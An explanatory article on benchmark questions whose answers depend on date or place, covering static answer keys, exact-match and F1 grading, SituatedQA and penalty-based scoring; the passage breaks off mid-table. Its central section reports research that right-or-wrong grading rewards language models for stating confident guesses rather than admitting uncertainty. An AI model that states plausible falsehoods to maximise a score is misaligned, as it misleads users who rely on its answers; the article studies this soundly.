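# Questions whose answers depend on date or place, and how fixed answer keys score them

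## How a factual question gets a single stored answer

A question-answering benchmark is a collection of questions with stored answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure the factual accuracy of language models, the text-generating programs behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. They put each question to the model, compare its response with the stored answer, and report how often the two agree. The stored answer, or list of acceptable answers, is called the answer key. Most keys are static, meaning nobody revises them after release.

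A single stored answer works for a question like "What metal has the highest melting point?", since the answer is tungsten everywhere and in every year. Many other questions have different correct answers depending on when or where someone asks them. The date, place or other circumstance that determines the answer is the question's context. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) formally defines a question as context-dependent if there are two contexts, *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ, whose correct answers differ (*a*ᵢ ≠ *a*ⱼ). *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) uses "evergreen" for questions whose answers stay the same over time and "mutable" for those whose answers change.

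The answer to "What city is the next winter olympics in" changes over time. The question comes from Natural Questions, a dataset that Google built from queries to its search engine, and its stored answer is "Beijing". Pletenev and colleagues list it among questions whose answer keys are out of date, and give the 2025 answer as Milan. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?", from the SituatedQA dataset, depends on place. It is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria.

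### Making the key

The people who typed the queries in Natural Questions did not know the answers, so annotators (people who label data) had to find them afterwards in Wikipedia pages. Each record in Google's original release contains the question, a copy of the Wikipedia page and the annotators' labels, so someone who doubts an answer can at least look at the page it came from.

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made a cut-down version of Natural Questions, called NQ-Open, to test systems that must find their own evidence. They kept only the questions with short answers, dropped answers of more than five tokens (a token here is roughly a word), and discarded the Wikipedia page. The length limit was meant to remove long extracts, but it also leaves little room for a key such as "1959 in the United States, 1996 in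 Nigeria". Researchers can download the dataset through TensorFlow, a Google software library, whose catalogue lists one field for the question and one for the answer strings in each record, but none for a date or place.

Readers therefore have to infer from the answer when "Beijing" was correct. Until early 2018, the next Winter Games were those in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Langone (2018), in *Winter Olympics 2022 in Beijing*, a *Time* article from 15 February 2018, already treated Beijing as the next host while the Pyeongchang Games were still going on. The annotator's information probably dates from about then or later, and the paper on Natural Questions came out in 2019. Pletenev and colleagues put the dataset's release in 2015, which cannot be right for this item, because the answer then was Pyeongchang. The query may be older than the label. If someone typed it in 2017, they were asking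 about Pyeongchang, and the key has never matched what they meant.

Questions whose answers depend on the date enter answer keys more easily than questions whose answers depend on the place. Zhang and Choi explain that annotators answer a date-dependent question with whatever is current that day and see no ambiguity. When a question depends on place, annotators disagree about which country to assume, and the question is often excluded from the dataset as ambiguous. Place-dependent questions are so scarce in existing datasets that Zhang and Choi had to make their own by deleting place names from NQ-Open questions.

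Some place-dependent questions could still get through if all the annotators assume the same country. For *SQuAD*, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) accepted only crowdworkers located in the United States or Canada to write the questions. The individual questions don't mention this restriction. A group of American annotators could all write 1959 for the states question without noticing that they had picked a country. The wording also doesn't always show that an answer depends on context. In Zhang and Choi's example, the capital of Kazakhstan, an annotator has to know some Kazakh history to know whether the answer has ever changed.

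### Comparing a response with the key

The strictest common grading method is exact match, which scores a response 1 if it is identical to the key after minor tidying, and 0 otherwise. The tidying usually converts text to lower case, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. If the key lists several strings, matching any of them scores 1.

Token F1 is more lenient and gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the fraction of the response's words that are also in the key, with recall, the fraction of the key's words that are also in the response:

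$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in response}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in key}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A Stanford course handout gives an example in which the key is "Albert Einstein" and the response is "Einstein". The exact match score is 0. Precision is 100%, because the only word in the response is in the key, and recall is 50%, so F1 is about 67%.

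Both measures date from early reading-comprehension tests and are still in use. *BOS Summary* (November 2026) reports them for QuAC, a dataset of questions in dialogue form. QuAC also requires a model to abstain to get credit when at least half of the reference answers to a question are "cannot answer". A model can therefore earn credit for abstaining, but only where annotators marked the question as unanswerable. For the states question, an annotator would have recorded a year, so abstaining would earn no credit.

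Word overlap is a poor test of longer responses, and many newer benchmarks instead use a second large language model (LLM) as a judge. The LLM judge receives the question, the key and the response, and decides whether the response agrees with the key. It can recognise that "the Chinese capital" and "Beijing" are the same place, but it still grades against the key. If its instructions are to treat "Beijing" as the truth, it should mark "the French Alps" wrong in 2026, just as exact match does.

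### What the model has to go on

A model can answer closed-book, relying on what it learned in training, or open-book, where it also gets documents, usually from a search system. Zhang and Choi describe the closed-book models of 2021 as trained on a single snapshot of web data. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. An open-book system can use information from after the cutoff, but only up to the date of its documents.

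The cutoff matters because a static key also has a date, even if nobody wrote it down, and the answers on those two dates can agree or disagree regardless of what is true on the day of the test. Suppose the key's answer to the Olympics question is Beijing, and three closed-book models take the test in December 2026, each naming the host that was next at its cutoff. The model with a 2019 cutoff answers Beijing and scores 1, nearly five years after the Beijing Games ended. The model with a 2024 cutoff answers Milan, which is also out of date, and scores 0. The model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 gives the only correct answer, "the French Alps", and also scores 0.

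### The next Winter Olympics, from 2018 to now

Keeping this key up to date would be difficult. "Beijing" was correct for about four years. With eight days of the Beijing Games left, NBC New York (2022) reported that Milan and Cortina d'Ampezzo would jointly host the next Winter Games, so "Milan" was already a simplification. Against a key of "Milan", the fuller response "Milan and Cortina d'Ampezzo" fails exact match and gets an F1 of 0.4, because only one of its four words is in the key.

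Since February 2026, the next Winter Games have been those of 2030. The International Olympic Committee (2024) chose the French Alps, a region rather than a city, to host them. According to Xinhua's *Le CIO confirme que Lyon accueillera les épreuves de sports de glace* (2026), the events will take place in five clusters: Lyon, Haute-Savoie, Savoie, the Briançon area, and Thialf, a venue in the Netherlands. An editor who insisted on a city might now choose Lyon, which will have most of the ice sports, but a few months ago might well have chosen Nice. The original plan put all the ice sports and the closing ceremony in Nice, until the city's new mayor refused to have a temporary rink in the football stadium. La Télé's *Le CIO approuve la carte JO-2030* (2026) reported the committee's approval of the move to Lyon on 22 June.

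The venue plan was still changing in December. The Straits Times' *French Alps 2030 events moved due to environmental concerns* covers the latest revision, which moves the moguls, aerials and big air events to other slopes in the same resort. The host is still the French Alps, and that is the best short answer at the end of 2026, but the question asks for one city, which no longer fits the facts very well.

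### Bare, qualified and conditional answers

A model can respond to a context-dependent question in ways other than naming one answer. The table gives an example of each main kind of response, assuming the user asks in December 2026.

| Kind of response | Definition | Winter Olympics question | States question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | A single answer, with no date or place attached | "The French Alps" | "1959" |
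| Qualified answer | An answer together with the date or place it holds for | "The French Alps, as of December 2026" | "1959, in the United States" |
| Conditional answer | Different answers for different dates or places | "Milan and Cortina d'Ampezzo if you mean 2026, the French Alps if you mean 2030" | "1959 in the United States, 1996 in Nigeria" |
| Clarification request | A question back to the user, in place of an answer | "Do you mean the next Games from today?" | "Which country do you mean?" |

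Which of these is most useful depends on the question. People who ask about the next Olympics nearly always mean the next one after today, so being asked to confirm that is tiresome. Asking is reasonable for the states question, unless the model already has the user's location.

The word-matching measures do not account for this. If the key for the states question is "1959", the bare answer scores 1 on both measures. The qualified answer contains the same year and is more informative, but it fails exact match, and its F1 is 0.4 because three of its four words are not in the key (the grader ignores "the"). The conditional answer also fails exact match and has an F1 of 0.25. The clarification request scores 0 on both. An LLM judge would probably accept the qualified answer. Whether it accepts the conditional answer depends on its instructions, since that answer contains both the key and a year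 that contradicts it.

### Three causes of the same zero

A model can score 0 on a question because its answer is wrong. For example, "Stockholm" is a wrong answer to the Olympics question whatever date is assumed, because Stockholm has never hosted a Winter Games.

The key may also be out of date. A model that answered "Milan" in 2025 was right, or nearly so, but scored 0 because the key was still "Beijing". Pletenev and colleagues point out that outdated keys can make correct responses look wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) calls the gap between static benchmarks and present-day models and facts *temporal misalignment*.

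A question may also leave out necessary context. Suppose a user in Lagos asks when states were last created, the model answers 1996, and the key is "1959". The model gave the user the right answer for Nigeria, and the key is still correct for the United States. The wording of the question fits both countries, but the benchmark's builders stored an answer for only one of them.

Expired keys and keys that are wrong for a place need different repairs. New information fixes an expired key, at least for a while, but updating will not make 1959 the right answer for Nigeria. Adding "1996" to the accepted answers does not solve the problem, since the grader would then accept 1996 for a user in Ohio too. The benchmark has to store the place with the answer, and graders have to compare each response with the answer for that place. This is situated grading, and it also works for dates. For example,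 the answer to "What city are the next Winter Olympics in, as of March 2018?" will always be Beijing.

Seen that way, an expired key is also a case of missing context, because "Beijing" went out of date only because nobody had stored a date with it. But in conversation a missing date has an obvious default, today, whereas nothing in the wording of the states question points to a country. On a benchmark even "today" is unclear, since it could be the day someone typed the query, the day an annotator labelled it, or the day a researcher runs the test.

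This most distorts comparisons between models from different years. A model that answered "Beijing" in 2021 and one that answers "the French Alps" in December 2026 are both right when they answer, but the older one scores 1 and the newer one 0. A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the newer model knows less about the Olympics.

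## Why right-or-wrong grading favours an unqualified guess

On a test that marks every response right or wrong, "I don't know" scores 0, and so does asking the user for clarification. A guess scores 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, so guessing never lowers the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

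"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models. Model A says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure and never states a falsehood. Model B is the same, except that it guesses wherever A would abstain. B gets every mark that A gets, plus a few for lucky guesses, so it ranks higher. Developers choose training data and methods partly by looking at benchmark scores, so this grading can lead them to produce models that guess when unsure.

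Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version that *Nature* published in April, give a short proof. A binary grader *g* assigns each possible response *r* a score of 0 or 1. It gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The model doesn't know which responses the grader accepts, but it can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Its expected score for a response is then

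$$\mathbb{E}[g(r)] = \Pr[g(r) = 1]$$

An abstention has an expected score of 0. Every possible grader accepts something and the list of responses is finite, so at least one other response must have a probability above 0 of being marked correct. The response with the highest expected score is therefore never an abstention. Even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the key has a higher expected score than abstaining.

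The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower score in the ordinary test came from abstaining.

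SimpleQA's grader at least records abstentions separately, which most graders don't. For the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, among them GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge to mark replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors, so a model may still score higher by making something up.

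The survey mostly covers mathematics, reasoning and programming, where few answers depend on the date or the country. It is good evidence that binary grading is the norm, but provides little evidence of how often context-dependent questions are graded this way.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks charge for mistakes and state the charge in the question. Each prompt would include a confidence target, *t*. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and explains that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

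$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 makes a mistake cost 1 point, a target of 0.75 makes it cost 3, and a target of 0.9 makes it cost 9. (The preprint gives 2 for a target of 0.75, but that is a slip. The formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) With a target of 0 mistakes are free, and the test is back to ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

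Exam boards have long used penalties of this kind, for example in India's engineering entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used them in specialised hallucination tests, usually without telling the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues object that no single behaviour is best when the penalty is hidden, because a cautious model scores better if it is high and a bold one if it is low. If the penalty is stated in the prompt, one model can adjust and do well at every level. They also want stated penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

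In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple technique for reducing hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers the same question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On SimpleQA without any stated scoring, the technique reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the technique.

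With a stated penalty of 1 point per mistake, the technique raised every model's average score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the technique. Even though they were told the penalty, they guessed so often that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The technique also improved scores when the stated penalty was zero, but that comparison is less informative because in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that includes one is less like real use.

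### When the model knows the facts but not the context

The standard examples in this argument are facts a model never learned, such as an obscure person's birthday. A model can also have learned the relevant facts but lack the context to choose between them. For example, it may have learned that the United States last created states in 1959 and that Nigeria last did so in 1996, but the question doesn't specify a country.

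Kalai and colleagues briefly discuss what they call latent context. In their example, a user who means landlines asks about phones, and the model answers about cellphones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it doesn't cover such cases. They suggest extending the theory to include a hidden context that the model can't see but the grader can use.

Their proof about abstaining already applies, though, because it concerns uncertainty about the grader, whatever its source. The following example uses their scoring but is not from their paper. A benchmark contains the question "When was the last time states were created?" with one stored answer. A model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the stored answer being "1959" (for the United States) and 0.3 to it being "1996" (for Nigeria). The table gives the expected score of each response, assuming the grader counts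 a clarification request as an abstention.

| Response | Right-or-wrong grading | Target *t* = 0.5 | Target *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1959" | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| "Which country do you mean?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "1959 in the United States, 1996 in Nigeria", if the judge accepts it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same answer, if the judge rejects it | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the bare answer scores 0.7 points more than the clarification request. With a confidence target of 0.75, the bare answer earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so asking is better. With a target of 0.5, the bare answer still scores higher, because 0.7 is above the target. Asking is better only when the target is higher than the model's confidence about the missing context.

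The conditional answer is correct for both countries, but it can earn the best or the worst score in the table, depending on how the judge classifies it. The stated scoring covers a correct answer, a mistake and "I don't know", but not a response that gives several answers and explains when each one holds. If the model estimates that the judge will accept the conditional answer with probability *q*, that answer has a higher expected score than the bare one when *q* is greater than 0.7. This holds whatever the penalty, because a penalty lowers each answer's expected score in proportion to its chance of being marked wrong. Raising the penalty can lead a model to ask instead of guessing, but only a change in what the judge accepts can lead it to replace a bare answer with a conditional one.

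Naming the country in an answer lets the user know where it applies but doesn't raise the model's score. "1959, in the United States" matches an American key but not a Nigerian one, so a judge that reads for meaning gives it the same 0.7 or −0.2 as "1959".

How much this matters depends on how uncertain the context is. If a question without a date or place can be taken to be about here and now, the most likely reading will often have a probability far above 0.7, and a short answer may be what the user wants. But a static answer key was written at an earlier date, which the model isn't given.

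### Graders and prompts that leave no room for a date

The example assumed a judge that reads for meaning. Word matching penalises an added date just as it penalises an added country. Against the key "Beijing", the response "Beijing, as of 2019" scores 0 on exact match and 0.4 on token F1. For a one-word key and a response of *n* different words that includes it, the F1 formula simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

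so each extra word takes something off. Deleting "as of 2019" raises the score from 0.4 to 1, although the model knows no more than before and the user has lost the date.

Some benchmarks use prompts that rule out a qualified answer. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find where each model's training data ends. Its prompt tells the model to "Generate only the answer, no additional comments", not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. An LLM judge then rates the response from 0 to 2 for its agreement with the stored answer, and a separate pass counts refusals.

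Models do use the permission to abstain. On questions about events after its apparent cutoff, one version of GPT-4o refused 99% of the time, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model from Google, refused 12.6%. Training may account for some of these refusals, since developers teach models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff. But the prompt allows only a bare answer or none, so a model that follows it can't add "as of 2024", even when that would give the most accurate response.

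This instruction does little harm in LLMLagBench, where many questions already contain the date, such as one about who was shot outside a New York hotel "early on December 4, 2024". It would do more harm with "What city is the next winter olympics in", which gives no date. FreshQA, a benchmark of questions about changing facts, also requires a definitive answer for full credit.

### How often benchmark questions leave something out

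Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimated how many benchmark questions are underspecified, meaning that nobody can settle what they mean without further information. They used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of research. The model classified 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified.

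These percentages are rough, because the classifier agreed with the correct label on 77% of the 150 questions that a linguist had checked. The category also covers much more than missing dates and places. Besides questions like "what's the capital?", which lacks a country, it includes questions about "the Giants", who could be a football or a baseball team, and requests for the "best" smartwatch, which depend on taste.

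The question in the paper's title comes from Natural Questions, where the answer key is "Manchester City". GPT-4o answered "Leicester City". The question doesn't specify the championship, the year or what counts as rich. The second division of English football has been called the Championship since 2004, and Manchester City have never played in it under that name, so the key makes sense only if "the championship" means something else. Leicester City played in it in 2023–24. GPT-4o's answer could be reasonable for the question as written, but it scores 0 on exact match against this key.

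Huang and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the underspecified questions, without changing the answer key, and tested each model on the original questions and the other model's rewrites. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 37.0% to 57.3% and Gemini's from 38.8% to 50.0%. Scores from an LLM judge also rose, from 58.0% to 73.4% for GPT-4o and from 54.9% to 68.1% for Gemini. The only F1 that fell was Gemini's on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, most of which already contained enough information.

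Huang and colleagues note that the gains are an upper bound, because the rewriting model had access to the key. They instructed it to write a question that the key would answer "without dispute". They checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with their keys, but a question can contain a clue without repeating the answer. Adding the name of a club's owner, for instance, makes the club easier to identify. They rewrote only the underspecified questions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of restored context from the benefit of an easier question.

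A much larger study also suggests this. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) took 369,837 questions from 13 datasets and used a language model to label each for 17 linguistic features, such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity. They produced six paraphrases of each question and had GPT-4o answer them. They classified a question as safe if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, borderline if one to three did, and risky if four or more did.

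Lack of specificity had the strongest association with risk. Vague questions had about 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier class. Watson and colleagues recommend adding a time, place or entity to them, especially when they are short.

In this study too, "hallucination" means disagreement with a stored answer. The score combined an LLM judge's verdict with two measures of textual similarity, but the verdict had a weight of 0.6 and the cut-off was 0.5, so the verdict decided every case. If GPT-4o gave an answer that was correct for a different year or country, and the judge followed the key, the answer counted as a hallucination. The study is also observational. Vague questions may differ from specific ones in other ways, such as being about more obscure subjects, and the paper does not claim that vagueness causes the errors.

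### The same questions with and without their subject

One way around that problem is to ask the same question twice, once in full and once with something missing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did this with 142 factual questions. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses. They removed the referent (the person or thing the question is about) and kept the same answer key. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They put both versions to five open-weight models (models anyone can download): Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. The table gives the pooled results.

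| Outcome | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or gave no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The five models asked at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%. Otherwise they guessed, and their guesses were wrong more often than their answers to the full questions. The models might have attempted easier or harder questions once the referent was removed, so Sadi and colleagues also looked at the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. In 97 cases the model was right only on the full question, and in 20 it was right only on the stripped one. The effect varied considerably between models. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, but Nemotron's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

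An answer counts as wrong here if it doesn't match the key. A model that answers "Lakota" to "Of which tribe was this chief?" may have correctly named Sitting Bull's people and still be marked wrong. But some stripped questions contained enough clues for a model to work out the original subject. The 52.0% therefore includes both failures to guess what the question's author had in mind and ordinary factual errors.

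The models rarely indicated that they were guessing. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to stripped questions (5.7%) stated an assumption about what the question referred to or mentioned that something was missing. This count came from a text search, which may have missed unusual wordings. Expressions of doubt such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to stripped questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference small enough to be chance. To use the states question as an illustration, the models sometimes asked which country was meant and often answered "1959", but hardly ever wrote "1959, if you mean the United States".

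The study nearly reported a quite different result because of how its human raters had scored clarification requests. The raters were two of the authors, and their rubric had a category for replies that declined to answer or only asked for more information, but they had labelled many such replies incorrect and a few correct. Their labels agreed on 92.5% of the factual responses that both had scored, but this normally reassuring figure reflected a shared mistake. Both raters had labelled all 19 of the clarification requests and refusals in that sample "incorrect".

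The authors used an AI system to help review 468 replies that contained clarifying or refusing language, and moved 247 of them to the abstention category. Of these, 238 were replies to stripped questions. Under the original labels, as many as 68% of replies to stripped questions would have counted as wrong, and the finding that models ask for clarification in about a third of cases would have disappeared. An earlier public release of the data used the uncorrected labels.

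The mistake also exposes a weakness in confidence targets. In the states example, asking beats guessing at a target of 0.75 because a clarification request scores 0. If graders mark the request wrong, as these raters did, it loses 3 points and becomes far worse than the guess. Sadi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks score clarification as a separate outcome that can earn credit. They also recommend recording whether an answer states the interpretation it assumes, which would let a benchmark distinguish a qualified answer from a bare one.

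Sadi and colleagues note that the guessing fits the prediction of Kalai and colleagues, but their experiment doesn't test the cause because it didn't vary the models' training or grading. Their prompt also requested answers given "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged questions and caveats. The models asked for clarification a third of the time, which a model shaped only by right-or-wrong grading would never do, so other parts of their training must encourage asking. A more direct test would train copies of one model, some with graders that credit requests for clarification and some with graders that don't, and compare how often each copy asks.

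The study also tested only five models, none of them proprietary, with reasoning turned off or at the lowest available setting. Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models were not given. Excluding these questions lowers the error rates, but they still increase from 34.1% to 48.8%.

For questions that depend on date or place, the experiment's main limitation is that the researchers removed referents, not years or countries. A missing referent is usually easy to notice, since anyone who reads "this chief" can tell that an earlier sentence is missing. But "When was the last time states were created?" and "What city is the next winter olympics in" both read as complete questions. Models probably ask for clarification less often when the missing item is a year or a country, but the experiment did not measure that.

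## SituatedQA: the same question at different dates and places

Zhang and Choi of the University of Texas at Austin released SituatedQA in September 2021. The dataset stores each answer with the date or place for which it is correct. It contains several thousand questions, many of them repeated with different dates or places. Zhang and Choi graded the same responses under two rules. One accepts only the answer for the stated date or place, and the other accepts the answer for any date or place stored with the question. The second rule more than triples the score on place questions.

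### Contexts and tasks

A context in SituatedQA has a type and a value:

$$c_i = (c^t_i,\; c^v_i)$$

The type $c^t_i$ is either time or place. For time, the value $c^v_i$ is a full date or a year. For place, it is a geopolitical entity such as a country or a city. Each context has an answer, $a_i$, which is correct if someone asks the question at that time or in that place.

For "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?", SituatedQA lists Reggie Miller for 2005 and Ray Allen for 2014. Stephen Curry took the record in December 2021, but Allen is still the correct answer for 2014.

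SituatedQA has two tasks. In the first, identification, a system receives a question and a context type, and decides whether the answer depends on that type of context. Zhang and Choi score this as a yes-or-no classification. In the second, the system receives the question with a particular date or place and answers it, and they score the answer by exact match. Neither task requires a system to recognise that an answer depends on context and also give the right answer for a known context in the same response.

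### Collecting the answers

The questions come from four existing English datasets: NQ-Open, WebQuestions, TyDi QA and MS MARCO. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, annotated them in three stages between October 2020 and March 2021.

1. **Identification.** Workers decided whether the answer depended on the date or the place. They labelled about 8,900 questions for time and 2,400 for place.
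2. **Collection.** For time questions, workers wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous answer and the date on which each became correct. For place questions, they found several places and the answer for each. This stage covered about 2,800 questions from NQ-Open.
3. **Validation.** Other workers saw all the timelines or place-and-answer pairs for a question and approved or revised them.

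The validators approved 70% to 85% of what they reviewed, depending on the type of context. So people disagreed about the answer fairly often, even when they had the date or place and could consult Wikipedia.

Zhang and Choi explain in *Datasheet for SITUATEDQA* that they kept only the two most recent answers to each time-dependent question, so the timelines are short. All the answers also had to be in Wikipedia, which favours well-documented places.

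Zhang and Choi then turned the timelines into test examples, each with a specific date. The table shows the three ways they chose the dates, with examples from their conference slides.

| Kind of example | How they chose the date | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The date on which an answer became correct | The newest US Supreme Court justice as of 26 October 2020 | Amy Coney Barrett |
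| Sampled | Up to two random dates or years between an answer's start and end | The same question as of 25 March 2019 | Brett Kavanaugh |
| Static | A random date from 2018 to March 2021, added to a question whose answer doesn't change | "Where is Belize as of 2020?" | Central America |

Questions with start dates are probably the easiest of those whose answers change, because an article about Barrett is likely to give the date of her appointment. Few articles mention 25 March 2019 in connection with Kavanaugh, so a system has to find the last appointment before that date and work out that no other came in between. Static examples test whether a system can ignore a date that doesn't affect the answer.

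### Making place questions by deleting the place

Zhang and Choi removed place names from existing questions using one program to find each name and another to analyse the sentence's grammar. If the name modified a noun, they deleted it. If it followed a preposition, they deleted the preposition too, so "Who is the president of the US?" became "Who is the president?" If the place was the subject, they replaced it with "we", which produced questions like "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" The stored answers to that question are "1st" for Tokyo and "3rd" for Shanghai.

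They skipped questions that named more than one place, that had three or fewer words left, or that the two programs analysed differently.

Nobody typed these shortened questions into a search engine. A person in Lagos might ask when states were last created, but "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" is an unusual question to ask a computer. The place results are therefore good evidence of how systems respond when the place is missing, but we can't infer much from them about how often real users leave it out.

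### How common these questions are

Zhang and Choi estimate that about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on context. They also cite, in their slides, an analysis of the full Natural Questions in which 20% of answers depended on when someone asked and 5% of questions specified a location.

Estimates that include all kinds of ambiguity are much higher. More than half of the questions in AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset based on the same Google queries, have several plausible answers, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). AmbigQA counts any source of ambiguity, such as two people with the same name. Its threshold is also low, because annotators were told to list every plausible answer they could find in Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues decided against using most of its labels for this reason, and because the annotators were inconsistent about how unclear a question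 had to be. The SituatedQA figure is more relevant to fixed answer keys because it counts only questions whose answers change with the date or place.

### The same responses under two grading rules

A record on Hugging Face's *SituatedQA Dataset* page illustrates the two rules. Its question is "where will the next summer and winter olympics be held", and its date is 2021. The "answer" field contains only "Japan and China", while "any_answer" also contains "Brazil and S. Korea". A model that responds "Brazil and S. Korea" scores 0 if the grader uses "answer" and 1 if the grader uses "any_answer", even though Brazil had hosted its Games five years earlier.

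Zhang and Choi applied both rules to DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), a model that searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and extracts an answer from them. They had trained it on NQ-Open and gave it only the question, without the date or place. The scores are percentages of exact matches.

| Type of question | Answer for the stated context only | Answer for any annotated context |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 19.4 | 28.1 |
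| Place | 6.1 | 22.6 |

Every response that passes the stricter rule also passes the looser one, so dividing the stricter column by the looser one gives the share of matching responses that fit the stated date or place. For time questions, 69% of the responses that matched a stored answer matched the one for the stated date. For place questions, only 27% matched the one for the stated place, and the other 73% were correct for somewhere else.

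Most of this follows from the set-up. A model that sees only the question cannot tell the Nigerian version of the states question from the American one, so it gives the same response to both. The response "1959" is correct for one of the two examples under the stricter rule and for both under the looser one. With *k* places that all have different answers, one fixed response can score at most 1/*k* under the stricter rule, however much the model knows. The gap is smaller for time questions partly because the dataset keeps at most two answers to each, and static questions have only one.

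Situated grading, the stricter rule, accepts only the answer that is correct for the asker's date or place. This is a fair test if the model knows that context, but otherwise the model scores mostly by guessing it correctly. The looser rule accepts any of the answers, which removes the luck and makes it a reasonable way to find out whether a model knows at least one of them. But it would accept "1959" as an answer to someone who asked about Nigeria, so a high score doesn't mean that users got answers that were true for them.

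Both rules use exact match, so a model scores 0 if it qualifies its answer, gives a conditional answer or asks for clarification. The looser rule strengthens the incentive to give a bare answer. In the previous section's example, the expected score for "1959" rises from 0.7 to 1 if the grader accepts the answer for either country, while asking for clarification still scores 0.

SituatedQA pairs each place with its answer, so a better scoring rule could check that a response matches 1959 with the United States and 1996 with Nigeria. Exact match cannot use these pairs.

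### Which country the model's answers fit

When a question doesn't name a place, a model's answers may fit some countries better than others. Zhang and Choi checked this by breaking down the scores on the shortened questions by the country whose answer they counted as correct. DPR scored 23.8 for the United States and 10.0 for India, the two most common places in the dataset, and 2.9 for rare places.

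SituatedQA's *Leaderboards* page lists an average of 9.1 for the same model over all the common places, including the United States and India. India's figure is only slightly above that average, so the default is mainly American, as Zhang and Choi conclude.

Little of the gap comes from the model knowing more about the United States than about the rare places. When Zhang and Choi added the place to the question, DPR's score for rare places rose from 2.9 to 22.1, not far below the 27.5 for common places. The model could often find the answer for a rare place when the question named the place. Later studies test which country models assume in legal and civic questions, where an answer for the wrong country can do more harm.

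### Adding the date or place to the question

Zhang and Choi added the context to each question, writing "as of" before a date and "in" before a place. They also tested BART, a closed-book model, and then fine-tuned (further trained) both models on SituatedQA's own examples. The table gives the overall results from the leaderboard.

| Model and type of question | Question alone | Context added | Context added, after fine-tuning |
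|---|---|---|---|
| BART, time | 16.2 | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| DPR, time | 19.4 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
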